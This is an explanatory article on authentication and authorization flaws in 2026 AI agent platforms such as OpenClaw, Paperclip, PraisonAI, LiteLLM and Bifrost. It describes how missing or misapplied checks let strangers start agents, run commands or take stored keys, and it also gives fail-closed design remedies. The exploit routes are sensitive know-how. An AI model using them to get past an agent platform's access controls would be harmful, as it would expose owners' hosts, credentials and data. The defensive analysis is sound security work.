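# Access control and authentication in AI agent platforms with several user interfaces

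## What an agent platform is and where its checks belong

An AI agent platform is software that runs AI agents, gives them tools, and lets people or programs direct them. An agent is a program built around a large language model. The model reads a request and chooses an action, and the surrounding software carries it out. Each action uses one of the agent's tools, which may read a file, open a web page, send a message or run a command. A platform usually has several interfaces for directing agents. People may use a command line, a web console or a chat app such as Telegram or Slack, while scripts call an API (a set of requests meant for programs).

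These callers should seldom have the same powers. Access control limits each caller to what the platform's owner intends. In 2026, advisories (public notices of a vulnerability and its fix) reported access control failures in the agent platforms OpenClaw, Paperclip and PraisonAI.

OpenClaw is an open-source platform for a personal assistant that works with the files, terminal and browser of the computer it runs on. Its developers intend it for one person or a small team, who reach it through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a command line, a web interface or a Mac app. It was released in November 2025. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, though stars are a better measure of attention than of use.

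Paperclip, also open source, groups agents into "companies", assigns them work and starts them through adapters, which connect each agent to the place where it runs. A developer can run Paperclip privately on one machine, or an organisation can host it for users who sign in. It also accepts requests from a command-line client and over an HTTP API. Much of the public detail about its flaws comes from *Breaking the Paperclip*, a report by Oasis Security, the identity-security company that found three of them.

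PraisonAI is for developers who define their agents in Python. They can run an agent from their own program or use the command line to start a server, which other operators access over the network with tokens. According to PraisonAI's documentation, a token can carry read, write or admin rights, but every authenticated client receives all three if nobody has configured a policy.

### From a message to a tool call

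Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw installation asks the assistant over Telegram to add up last month's invoices, which are in a folder on the office computer. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes OpenClaw's source code in enough detail to follow the message into the system.

The Telegram adapter receives the message first. It is a chat channel, an interface that carries messages from an outside service. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist, which names the only people who may write to the agent. It then works out which conversation the message belongs to and places it in a queue at the gateway, the server component that receives requests from all the interfaces and passes them to agents. The gateway takes each conversation's messages one at a time and starts the agent.

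The agent's software now combines its standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the new message into one text and sends it to the language model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with certain inputs, rather than opening any folders itself. The agent's software runs some tools directly, such as one that fetches a web page. It sends a command for the office computer back to the gateway, which forwards it to a small program on that machine to run. The model then receives the result and may call another tool or write the answer, which the Telegram adapter sends out.

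On this path, the adapter checks the sender's Telegram identity first. After that, the message carries a session key, which is a label for the conversation. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, this key only routes messages and is not proof of anyone's authority. So if a later step depends on whether the sender is an administrator, the software must pass that fact along to it.

If the owner had typed the same request at the command line, it would not have gone through the adapter or its allowlist. A command-line client connects directly to the gateway and identifies itself with a device key and, usually, a shared token or password. The request then reaches the same agent and tools.

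### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who the caller is, meaning the person, program or agent making the request. Authorization decides whether the caller may perform the requested action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes the two in its glossary. Either can fail while the other works, and Paperclip has had both kinds of failure.

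Paperclip's authorization failed when users imported companies. A Paperclip company holds agents together with their tasks and settings, and only an instance administrator, who manages the whole installation, could create one directly. But users could also import a company from a file, and the import route required only "board" access, which anyone with an account could obtain without help. Authentication worked, in that the key on the request was valid and belonged to the account that used it (though with open registration and no email verification, an account was little evidence of who was behind it). The import route lacked the administrator check, which Paperclip added in version 2026.416.0.

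The authentication failure was in Paperclip's local mode, in which the server listens only on loopback, the network address a computer uses to reach itself. Paperclip treated every request that arrived there as coming from the administrator. That assumption is reasonable for a program the owner has started, but not for a web page open in the owner's browser, because the browser runs on the same computer. Oasis Security showed that a hostile page could send requests to Paperclip through DNS rebinding, a manipulation of domain names. The authorization rule correctly allowed administrators to import companies and start agents, but Paperclip applied it to the wrong caller. Paperclip now checks the host name in each request and rejects the page's requests before they reach the API.

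The distinction matters in practice because the repairs differ. The problem on the import route was a properly signed-in user, so a stronger login would not have helped there. Local mode would still have been vulnerable with a stricter list of administrator operations.

### Permission levels, scopes and trust boundaries

A permission level is a rank or role, such as viewer, operator or administrator, that determines which operations a caller may use. An operation is something the platform can do, such as changing its configuration, regardless of the path the request takes. A scope is a named permission attached to a credential, so one person can hold several credentials with different scopes. For example, the administrator of a PraisonAI gateway might give a monitoring script a token with only the read scope. Someone who stole that token could read but not change anything, even though an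 administrator issued it.

A trust boundary separates two sides that are not equally trusted, so the platform must check requests that cross it. The designers choose where to draw the boundary, and that choice determines what counts as a flaw. OpenClaw's developers draw it around the whole gateway. According to them, one gateway serves a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and everyone who can message an agent shares that agent's power to use its tools. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can read other users' conversations on the same gateway, and the developers close vulnerability reports about this default.

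Paperclip keeps each company's data separate so that several companies can share one server. Oasis Security found that a caller who knew the ID of an agent's run could fetch the issues attached to it, because Paperclip didn't check whether the caller was allowed to see that company's data. Paperclip accepted this as a vulnerability and added the check.

Being able to read someone else's records is therefore a defect in Paperclip but normal behaviour in OpenClaw. Putting two rival teams on one OpenClaw gateway is a deployment mistake, and the fix is to give each team its own gateway, preferably under a separate operating-system account or on a separate machine.

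### Complete mediation

The rule that governs these checks is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder listed it in 1975 as one of eight design principles for computers shared by people with different authority, in the first part of their paper, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*.

They concluded from this rule that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so good authorization depends on good authentication. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running. They were also suspicious of any system that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the caller's authority may have changed in the meantime. This warning is relevant to agent platforms because a client may keep one connection to the gateway open for a long time.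 According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, changing a person's assigned role immediately closes their open connections, and the new role applies when they reconnect.

Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, a system refuses every request that no rule permits. If somebody forgets to write a rule, a legitimate user is blocked and complains. In a system that allows everything except what a rule forbids, a forgotten rule lets an intruder through, and normal use doesn't reveal the mistake. Engineers now say that the first system fails closed and the second fails open.

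Paperclip's authenticated mode failed open in this way. It labelled requests without credentials as having "no actor" and could pass them on, leaving each route's code to refuse them. If a developer forgot to add that refusal, anyone could use the route. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes the opposite design, in which the gateway determines the scope each request needs before acting on it and denies any method without an assigned scope.

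### Why several interfaces leave gaps

A route is a path by which a request can reach an operation. A verification gap is a route on which an authentication or authorization check is missing, weaker than elsewhere, or applied to the wrong identity. In Paperclip, the import route had a weaker check than direct creation, and local mode applied a correct check to the wrong identity.

Extra interfaces make such gaps more likely, partly because developers tend to write the checks for each one separately. OpenClaw's adapters for 15 messaging services each have their own allowlist and their own way of checking that incoming messages are genuine. Suwansathit and colleagues found that a recurring error in these adapters was identifying senders by details that can change on the messaging service. The gateway's network interface and the chat channels together account for just over half of the 470 OpenClaw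 advisories they studied, although this share also reflects where researchers chose to look.

The interfaces also supply different evidence of identity. A chat channel supplies an account on an outside service, but a Telegram account number, for example, doesn't show whether its holder is an administrator. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a direct client may present a shared secret and a signed device key, while in some configurations the gateway relies on headers that a trusted proxy adds. A developer has to map each kind of evidence to a permission level, and may get one of the mappings wrong.

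All these interfaces lead to the same operations, sometimes through one another. OSV's *Gateway operator.write Can Reach Admin-Class Channel Allowlist Persistence via chat.send*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a case in OpenClaw. The gateway reserved direct configuration changes for callers with the administrator scope, while callers with the lesser write scope could send chat messages. But the platform also accepted commands inside chat messages, and one of them changed the list of people allowed to message the agent. The gateway correctly authenticated the caller and allowed the message, but the code behind the command did not check the caller's scope again, so a caller with only the write scope could make a change reserved for administrators. OpenClaw fixed the gap in version 2026.3.24.

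A sensible design authenticates callers at the interface, authorizes their requests at the operation, and carries their identity and permissions intact between the two. A platform with five interfaces and forty operations has up to 200 routes, or more if one interface can feed another. If each interface does its own authorization, developers must get every route right and revisit them all with every new feature. Authorizing at the operation reduces this to forty checks. Authentication has to stay at the interface because only the Telegram adapter, for example, can authenticate a Telegram message.

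An error in a shared check opens every interface at once, and Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise mechanisms on which all users depend. Their advice to keep mechanisms small and simple partly addresses this risk, since a reviewer can read one short check line by line but can hardly do so for 200 scattered ones.

The language model is a poor place for any of these checks, because a persuasive message may change its decision. OpenClaw's developers advise operators to decide first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and to assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

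### What a missing check can cost

In many web applications, a missing check lets someone read or change records. On an agent platform, the same mistake can give them control of the computer, because the platform's settings may specify a program to run. Paperclip, for example, has an adapter that runs a command of the user's choosing on the server. The feature is legitimate, but anyone who can add an agent with that adapter and wake it can run code with the server's privileges. Because of the import flaw, a stranger on the network could register an account on a default installation and end up running commands on the host. The flaw scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale, CVSS.

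The damage can spread beyond that machine because agents hold credentials for other services. Oasis Security lists source repositories, local credentials, secrets passed to agents and internal network services among the things an intruder might reach from a Paperclip server. OpenClaw's assistant can run shell commands, change files and send messages in its owner's name. By default, it runs commands on the host without asking for approval. Its developers chose this deliberately for a single trusted operator, and it makes checking who is calling more important.

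Complete mediation doesn't stop an intruder who has found a route without a check. The principle of least privilege, also described in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, limits the damage in that case by giving every program and user only the privileges their job requires. For example, an intruder can get less from a gateway that runs under its own operating-system account and holds only the credentials its agents need.

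## Listing every interface and deciding who may do what

Giving callers only the privileges they need requires knowing which operations the platform can perform and how requests reach them. The first step is therefore to list the interfaces, the routes they expose, the operations those routes reach and the permission level each operation should require.

### Drawing up the inventory

A platform's own description of its interfaces may be incomplete. An OpenClaw gateway sends each connecting client a list of its methods, the named requests that make up its API. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol RPC methods*, this list deliberately omits some methods that clients can call, including one that starts a web login. A reviewer should therefore read the code that registers the routes and compare it with what a running server accepts.

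A port scan won't reveal every interface, because OpenClaw serves WebSocket and HTTP requests on the same port. One optional HTTP route imitates OpenAI's chat API so that existing chat software can talk to an agent. According to OpenClaw's *OpenAI chat completions*, enabling it also opens four more routes, including ones that list models and create embeddings. Another HTTP route, which runs a single tool directly, is always on.

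Plugins can add their own routes, so the inventory changes whenever somebody installs one. For example, an optional OpenClaw plugin offers selected administrative methods over HTTP. Plugins may also send requests from inside the gateway. GitLab's *GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728* (2026) describes a flaw that always gave these internal requests broad administrator scopes, so a plugin's HTTP routes could trigger administrator-only actions. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* describes agent tools that also send requests straight to the gateway's router without opening a connection, though scope checks still apply.

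Old code belongs in the inventory as long as it runs, including any replaced server that the package still ships. In July 2026, OpenClaw had two ways of approving a node, a device that gives the agent access to its camera, screen or command line. The legacy methods kept their approvals in a separate store. By late October, the developers had moved these records into the main store.

Chat commands and import functions are easy to overlook because one route can lead to many operations. An inventory arranged by operation would have listed Paperclip's import function next to direct company creation, making the difference between their checks obvious. Such an inventory also has to split some methods. OpenClaw's method for deleting conversations needs two entries because it requires the write scope for archived conversations and the administrator scope for all others.

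The default setting of each interface is also worth recording. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that a normal installation listens only on loopback, while the container images listen on an exposed address. Most chat channels send a stranger a code that the owner must approve, but a few accept anyone in the same workspace.

### The access matrix

An access matrix sets the operations against the permission levels. Take an illustrative platform with five interfaces (a command line, a web console, an HTTP API, a WebSocket API and chat), four permission levels and 30 operations. Five rows of its matrix might look like this:

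| Operation | Viewer | Contributor | Manager | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a conversation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Start an agent | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Approve a new device | no | no | yes | yes |
| Import agents from a file | no | no | no | yes |
| Change the configuration | no | no | no | yes |

With 5 interfaces, 4 levels and 30 operations, there are 5 × 4 × 30 = 600 access decisions. If permissions don't depend on the interface, 4 × 30 = 120 rules cover them all. The owner may still want exceptions, such as a ban on configuration changes from chat. Exceptions are easiest to review if they only remove permissions, because the 120 rules then remain an upper limit on what anyone can do.

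The code may be much more complicated than the rules. If each interface has its own check for each operation, developers must write 150 checks. If, for illustration, each check has an independent 1% chance of being missing, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%. With one shared check per operation, developers write only 30, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%.

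Both designs have the same average number of open routes. With separate checks it is 150 × 0.01 = 1.5, and with shared checks it is 30 × 0.01 × 5 = 1.5, because each missing check opens all five interfaces. The shared design is still safer because an intruder needs only one open route and is less likely to find any. Its gaps are also easier to detect because a tester can find them from any interface, while a gap in a separate check shows up only on that check's interface.

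Real mistakes cluster rather than occurring independently. For example, 13 of the OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied come from the same mistake, matching chat senders by a name that can be changed. For the same average rate of mistakes, clustering makes the chance of having at least one lower than 78%, but a platform that has one probably has several.

Under default denial (also called failing closed), a missing rule blocks an operation instead of exposing it. OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) describes how, without this safeguard, some internal calls to OpenClaw's gateway used broad default scopes, and a chat user who was not the owner could reach actions meant for the owner. In version 2026.2.19, the developers put each method's scope in a single table and added tests to check that every core method has an entry.

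The same principle applies to lists of settings. OpenClaw once let agents change any configuration setting not on a list of forbidden ones, but the list missed some that affected network behaviour and credential forwarding. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, version 2026.4.23 replaced that list with a short list of permitted settings.

Denying access by default doesn't protect an operation if its rule requires the wrong permission or if a route doesn't check the rules. OSV's *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf* reports that OpenClaw's method for approving nodes required the write scope. It should have required the pairing scope, and also administrator rights for nodes that can run commands. OpenClaw's WebSocket interface required the read scope to list models, but OSV's *GHSA-68f8-9mhj-h2mp* shows that the equivalent HTTP route accepted any valid token without checking its scopes.

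If we assume that one check in a thousand has a fault of this kind, the chance of at least one fault is about 14% with 150 separate checks and about 3% with 30 shared ones.

### OpenClaw's roles and scopes

Every client that opens a WebSocket connection to an OpenClaw gateway takes one of two connection roles, operator or node. Operators are people and programs that direct the platform, for example through the command line or web console. Nodes are devices that provide capabilities. Each role can call only its own methods. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, also reports these two roles in OpenClaw's code, with a scope requirement on each method.

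A node sends the gateway a list of the commands it offers, and the gateway checks the list against its own allowlist. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake* adds a third role, worker, for cloud machines that run agents. Workers connect by a separate path and can call only five methods, none of which belongs to the operator's API.

Scopes divide up the operator's powers. The July 2026 documentation listed six, and OpenClaw had eight by September. By the end of October, it had added two more for people who need access only to conversations.

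| Scope | What it allows | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| `operator.read` | Reading status, lists, logs and conversations | July |
| `operator.write` | Sending messages, running tools, changing voice settings and relaying commands to nodes | July |
| `operator.admin` | Everything, including configuration, updates and high-risk approvals | July |
| `operator.pairing` | Managing the approval and removal of devices and nodes | July |
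| `operator.approvals` | Handling requests to approve commands and plugin actions | July |
| `operator.talk.secrets` | Reading the voice configuration with its secrets | July |
| `operator.questions` | Reading and answering questions from agents | September |
| `operator.talk` | Starting, steering and ending voice sessions | September |
| `operator.sessions.read` | Reading the conversations visible to the caller, without general read access | October |
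| `operator.sessions.write` | Starting and continuing the caller's own work, and organising it | October |

The administrator scope includes all the others, and the write scope includes read, talk and both session scopes. A plugin may choose the scope for a method it adds, but OpenClaw reserves certain families of method names, such as those for configuration and updates. Methods with these names always require the administrator scope.

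A method's scope determines whether a request reaches the code that handles it. That code may then apply a stricter check to the specific action requested. For example, when a chat message contains a configuration command, OpenClaw's handling code checks for the administrator scope. Similarly, a caller with the pairing scope may approve a new device but cannot give it operator scopes that the caller lacks.

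The first gate can itself depend on the details of a request. Listing folders on the gateway's own computer requires the write scope, and the handler restricts non-administrators to the agents' workspaces. Listing folders on a node requires the administrator scope, so a reviewer who records only one scope per method will get parts of the matrix wrong.

Scopes belong to a connection, so they don't by themselves distinguish one member of a team from another. For that, an administrator can define named roles, such as guest or maintainer, and assign them to people whose identity the gateway has verified. A named role limits which agents a person may run and whether that person may see other people's conversations. It also sets a ceiling on scopes. In outline, OpenClaw works out the scopes for a verified person like this:

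effective scopes = (device scopes ∪ identity grant) ∩ session cap ∩ role ceiling

The device scopes come from the device's approval, and the identity grant comes from a list of verified people in the gateway's configuration. The session cap is an optional limit in the request. The union (∪) combines two sets of permissions, and the intersection (∩) keeps only what both sets allow. A broader scope also counts as the narrower scopes it includes, so someone with the write scope and a read-only role has read access. A named role can't add permissions, so assigning the wrong one may leave somebody with too much access, but no more than their credentials already gave them. If nobody has configured any named roles, roles place no ceiling on permissions.

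### Why a shared password restores full scope

An OpenClaw gateway can accept a single shared token or password from everyone who directs it. A caller on an HTTP route may also send a header asking for fewer scopes. However, some routes ignore that header when the caller uses the shared token or password, including the OpenAI-compatible routes, the route that runs a single tool and the routes that return conversation history. According to OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API*, the caller instead gets all six scopes listed in the July documentation, including administrator.

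The shared secret doesn't identify the caller, because everyone who knows it presents the same evidence. The request for fewer scopes also comes from the caller, so a thief could leave it out. OpenClaw's developers therefore treat anyone with the shared secret as a fully trusted operator.

Honouring a request for read-only access would limit the damage from a bug in a non-malicious script, and a developer who asks for that access may reasonably expect to get it. On these routes, though, an access matrix would have one column instead of four. A monitoring script that holds the gateway password has administrator access, even if its author intended it only to read data.

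The gateway does honour the header when a trusted proxy has already identified the caller, or when the owner has turned off authentication and relies on a private network. In both cases, a request without the header gets the full default set, so a proxy meant to restrict people must add the header to every request or rely on named roles.

By default, the single-tool route blocks a dozen dangerous tools, including those that run shell commands or delete files. This gives little protection against someone with the shared secret if the owner has also enabled the chat route, because the same secret works there and an agent started through that route can use any tool its own policy allows. OpenClaw advises owners to keep both routes off the public internet. For a script that needs only read access, it is better to use a separate device credential over WebSocket, where the gateway enforces the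 credential's scopes.

### Separate installations or separate users in one

The matrix so far lists what each level may do, but not whose data it may do it to. If several customers share a platform, a manager at one company should not be able to read another company's conversations. The owner can run a separate installation for each group of people who trust each other, or use one installation that keeps the groups' data separate.

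OpenClaw recommends a separate installation for each customer. Its *Multi-tenant hosting* describes Fleet, an experimental tool that creates a complete gateway in a separate container for each customer. Each gateway has its own stored data, credentials, chat accounts and network, and accepts connections only through the host's loopback address. If a developer forgets an ownership check, a customer who exploits the mistake can reach only their own data unless they also break out of the container or find another path to someone else's gateway.

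The customers must still trust whoever runs the host, since that person can read their data and credentials. Customers who don't need separate virtual or physical machines with separate administrators. Fleet doesn't restrict outgoing connections, so the host's owner has to add a firewall if a customer needs one.

Separate gateways can help even when one person owns everything. Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup* describes a single gateway that had loaded 14 secrets and made them visible to all 15 of its agents, so the agents for work could see the token for a personal Telegram bot. *ADR-002* (2026), a design record for a system that hosts OpenClaw for several customers, also chooses one gateway per customer. The considerations it lists include compliance, differences in load and keeping one customer's failure from affecting the others.

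The drawback of separate installations is that each needs its own process, storage, configuration, credentials and upgrades. Fleet manages only one host. It also has no shared chat accounts, so a company with 50 customers on Telegram would need 50 bots. People in different installations also can't work in the same conversation.

Sharing one installation avoids much of this. *Securing the Agent* (2026) adds that the cost of running models grows with N × M if N customers each have their own copy of M models, but only with M if they share them. For 50 customers and three models, sharing means three deployments instead of 150. The saving matters to a company that hosts its own models, but it doesn't require a shared gateway, because 50 separate gateways can all call the same three models.

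A shared installation needs an ownership check wherever it handles customers' data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that with n tools and m database tables, developers can forget this check in on the order of n × m places. A query without the check returns another customer's rows without an error, so nobody notices.

They prefer to put the filter in the database. The application's account can read only filtered views of the tables, and any query on the tables themselves fails. If the team can't change the database, all queries can go through one module that always adds the filter, but anyone who bypasses that module can reach every customer's data. The production system they measured used this weaker method. Filtering also made some queries slow. One way of checking whether a row belonged to any of the caller's customers took 57 times as long as the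 alternative, and the faster query needed an index that some tables lacked.

Agent platforms need to separate more than database rows between users. The design in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) keeps a separate context, memory and record of tool use for each user, so that one person's instructions or data can't influence another's agent. The toolkit for building coding agents described in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) uses containers to separate users' processes and files. The paper warns that model keys, secret stores and connections to external tools still need access control if users share them, and it leaves a full security audit of shared deployments for later.

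OpenClaw now partly separates guests within a gateway. A named role can require a sandbox, which gives each guest a separate sandbox and workspace. But the sandbox covers only the session's command and file tools. Some ways of running code still use the gateway's process, and cloud workers receive the agent's shared GitHub identity. A guest with permission to view other people's sessions can read their complete shared transcripts, including tool output. The write scope still authorises operations across the whole gateway, whatever limits the role puts on conversations.

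On this evidence, separate installations are better for people who don't trust each other, because one forgotten check is much less likely to expose everybody. Named roles in a shared gateway suit a team whose members could tolerate seeing each other's work. A service with thousands of small customers may find a full installation for each too expensive. It could instead share the management software and give each agent its own container and only the secrets it needs. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents across an organisation, has roughly this design. The service would still need correct ownership checks in the shared parts.

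## Requiring authentication on every network interface

Scopes, named roles and ownership checks all depend on knowing who the caller is. If a network interface doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who can reach it can use whatever it offers, and on an agent platform that often includes starting an agent. Several interfaces accepted unauthenticated callers in 2026. Some had authentication switched off by default, and others ignored the key their owner had set. One let the caller in when a check failed. The rest relied on developers to protect each new route themselves, and the developers missed some.

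Two of the cases, LiteLLM and Bifrost, are proxies that pass requests from an organisation's software to many model providers. Both also connect agents to outside tools and data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a stranger who gets into the proxy may be able to use those tools.

### Authentication that is off by default

OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) describes CVE-2026-44338, a flaw in an older API server included in PraisonAI's package. One of the server's routes listed the owner's agents, and another ran the owner's configured workflow. Both routes called a function to check the caller's token, but a fixed value in the source code turned authentication off, which made the function approve every request. A reviewer searching for routes without a check would have found none.

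When an owner started this server directly, it listened on 0.0.0.0, which means it accepted connections through every network the computer was on. The sample configuration in PraisonAI's deployment tool also used this address with authentication off, so an owner who copied it would put an open server on the network.

The damage depended on the workflow, because the server ignored the text of the caller's message and ran only what the owner had configured. A stranger couldn't give the agents new instructions but could run the workflow repeatedly at the owner's expense and read the results. PraisonAI fixed the server in version 4.6.34, but according to Rapid7, its code generator kept producing servers without authentication by default until version 4.6.40.

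Bifrost had the same default on a more powerful interface, its management API, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026). This API can register MCP clients, including a type that starts a program on the server. With authentication off, Bifrost accepted such a registration from anyone and started the program immediately. An intruder could also take the API keys that Bifrost stores for every connected model provider. The flaw, CVE-2026-90898, has a severity score of 9.8.

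The standard Bifrost program listens only on loopback, but its official container image listens on all addresses. Other computers can therefore reach the management API once the owner publishes the container's port. Someone who tried the program on a laptop and then deployed the container could expose the API without changing any Bifrost settings.

Version 2.1.0 does not let unauthenticated callers register this type of client. Version 2.0.0 had already fixed a related flaw that let them install a plugin from a web address. The Hacker News traces both flaws to the same default, but each fix blocks only one dangerous operation, so owners should turn on management authentication as well as upgrade. JFrog, the security company that found both flaws, advises anyone who ran an exposed server without authentication to treat it as compromised and replace its keys.

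### Settings that have no effect

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-474* (2026), which reproduces advisory GHSA-cfh6-vr3j-qc3g, describes a missing authentication check in PraisonAI's WebSocket gateway. The owner could set a token in the configuration, but the gateway never checked it, so it accepted every connection and processed its messages. A separate route gave anyone the names of the registered agents. A stranger could then send an agent instructions, which it might carry out with its tools. This is worse than running a fixed workflow, and the severity scores reflect the difference, at 9.1 for the gateway and 7.3 for the older server. PraisonAI fixed the gateway in version 4.5.97.

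The person who reported the flaw suggested checking the token before accepting the connection. That is the right place for the check, but the suggested code follows this rule:

*Refuse the caller if a token is configured and the caller's token is different.*

If the owner hasn't configured a token, this rule admits everybody. A version that fails closed would be:

*Admit the caller only if a token is configured and the caller's token matches it.*

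The two rules give the same result on a properly configured gateway, where the owner has set a token, so a tester also has to try a gateway with no token to tell them apart.

The same kind of mistake appeared in a newer PraisonAI command, `serve agents`. The May advisory about the older server had described this command as safer, partly because it has an `--api-key` option. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55538* explains that PraisonAI passed the key to the function that builds the server, but that function never used it, so callers with the wrong key or none could run the agents. The command listened only on loopback by default, so the people most at risk were those who had opened it to a network and were relying on the key.

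Another group of routes in the same server did check for a token, but they read the expected token from an environment variable, so the command-line option had no effect there either. An owner who tested one of those routes without a token would have seen the request refused and might have concluded that the whole server was protected.

In version 4.6.58, PraisonAI built a check from the option's value and attached it to every route that runs an agent.

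### A failed check that lets the caller in

LiteLLM's MCP endpoint recognised invalid tokens but let their holders in anyway, because the same header could carry either LiteLLM's own key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub, which LiteLLM was meant to forward to a tool server. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) traces the mistake through the code. LiteLLM first tried the token as one of its own keys. If that failed, it assumed the token was meant for an outside service and continued with an empty identity, so any invented token gave access.

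Failing one check doesn't show that a token would pass another. Forwarding the token is reasonable if the tool server will check it, but some tool servers use other methods, such as a stored API key. When LiteLLM forwarded tokens to those servers, there was no reason to expect a later check of the caller.

Corgea, a security company, describes the repair in version 1.84.0. LiteLLM now identifies which tool servers a request is for and allows the fallback only if all of them are configured for OAuth2, the standard under which outside services issue these tokens. Otherwise, or if it can't identify the tool server, it refuses the request. The developers added tests for these cases.

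An intruder could list and call only the tools available to the empty identity. These included the tools on any server opened to every user through a LiteLLM setting, because that setting also covered the empty identity. A calendar opened this way would expose appointments, and a database tool might let the intruder run queries. The documented impact doesn't include theft of the model providers' API keys.

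OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), which reproduces the original advisory, GHSA-7488-6r32-c95q, advises owners who can't upgrade to disable the MCP routes or block them at a reverse proxy, a server that relays requests to another server. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September 2026. CISA set a deadline of 16 September for fixing it, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in CISA's KEV Catalog* (2026). The catalogue lists only flaws with evidence of exploitation, and Shriki reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, also saw attackers use this one against its honeypots, decoy servers for observing attacks.

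### Protection added one route at a time

Paperclip relied on each route to reject unauthenticated requests, but several routes lacked the check. Advisory GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j covers these routes, including the one for issues attached to an agent's run. Oasis Security found that unauthenticated users could also read the instructions Paperclip gives its agents, which explain its API and how to authenticate. An open health-check route disclosed the version, the deployment mode and whether server setup was complete.

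The last two routes didn't give an attacker control, but they made an attack easier to plan. The version number, for instance, helps an attacker work out which known flaws a server still has.

Closing all these routes would have caused problems for legitimate callers. A new agent may need instructions before it has a credential, so Paperclip version 2026.416.0 added separate onboarding routes tied to an invitation and required authentication for the general ones. It kept the health route open but reduced what an unauthenticated caller can see there.

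9router, a tool that connects coding agents to model providers, had a central authentication check in its middleware, which is code that runs before a route's own code. But the middleware ran only on eight listed routes or groups of routes. According to the advisory in CIRCL's *CWE-306*, more than 40 other routes had no authentication. In May 2026, the developers added a feature that starts local programs as MCP tools, but didn't add its routes to the list. Anyone who could reach the server could combine two of the new routes to run commands on it. The developers fixed this in version 0.4.37.

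9router's central middleware left some routes open because it only protected groups of routes that a developer had added to a list, and two groups were missing. The smallest fix the advisory suggests is to add those two groups. That would protect the known routes, but any new group would be open unless somebody remembered to list it.

The same CIRCL page has an advisory for Network-AI, a system for coordinating agents. Its MCP endpoint had no authentication and listened on all addresses by default. The endpoint exposed 22 tools, including ones that changed the configuration, stopped agents and created security tokens. An intruder might have created a token to use later, so an owner who closes such an endpoint should also revoke any tokens issued while it was open.

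### Refusing requests by default

The safer design is for the server to authenticate every caller in a single check before any route's code runs. It rejects any request without a valid identity unless the route is on a short list of public ones, so developers need to take an extra step only to make a route public. Oasis Security recommended this approach after its work on Paperclip. The server must still check later whether the caller is authorized to perform the specific operation.

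The authentication check has to cover every request and connection the server accepts. Some web frameworks run certain middleware only for ordinary HTTP requests, so a developer may need to protect WebSocket connections separately. Extra groups of routes also need review, since PraisonAI's protected and unprotected routes ran in one process and LiteLLM's MCP endpoint had its own authentication code.

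The public list might contain the sign-in page, a health route that reports only whether the server is running, and the routes a new user needs to accept an invitation. Each entry should give the exact path and method, because a loose match can expose other routes. Kestra, a workflow automation program, had one public configuration route, but its check let through any path that ended in the same word. According to Digital Matters, this allowed strangers to create and run workflows. CISA added that flaw, CVE-2026-49869, to its catalogue on the same day as LiteLLM's.

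An exact list can still fail if the security check and the rest of the server match a request to different routes. VPNCentral's *Critical LiteLLM Flaw Can Allow Authentication Bypass Through Host Header Injection* attributes one such flaw, CVE-2026-49468, to a mismatch between how LiteLLM checked routes and how it handled requests. A caller who could send an arbitrary host name could exploit the mismatch to bypass authentication.

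To avoid such a mismatch, a developer can mark a route as public in its own definition and have the server read that mark after it has selected the route. The steps would be:

1. Try to authenticate the caller.
2. Find the route that matches the request.
3. Refuse an unauthenticated caller unless that route is marked public.
4. Run the route's code, including its authorization check.

This differs slightly from rejecting every unknown caller before looking up the route, but it still ensures that no private route runs for an unauthenticated caller. The security check also no longer has to interpret the path separately.

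A server should treat an error in checking credentials the same way it treats missing credentials. If it can't reach its store of keys, it should refuse the request. A database failure could then lock everyone out, including the person trying to repair it. A recovery command that works only for someone with access to the server's files is safer than accepting unauthenticated requests during the failure.

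Developers can also use types to make this mistake less likely. LiteLLM could create an empty identity of the same type as a verified one, and later code accepted it. If the program can create an identity only from a successful check, forgetting to handle a failure causes an error instead of giving an anonymous caller access. Public routes can represent unknown callers with a separate type that private routes don't accept.

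### Refusing to start without a credential

A server should refuse to start if it would listen on anything other than loopback and the owner hasn't set a credential. The error message should identify what is missing. This check would have stopped PraisonAI's older server and Bifrost's container from starting in their default configurations. It wouldn't have helped with PraisonAI's `--api-key` option, because the owner had set a key and the server ignored it.

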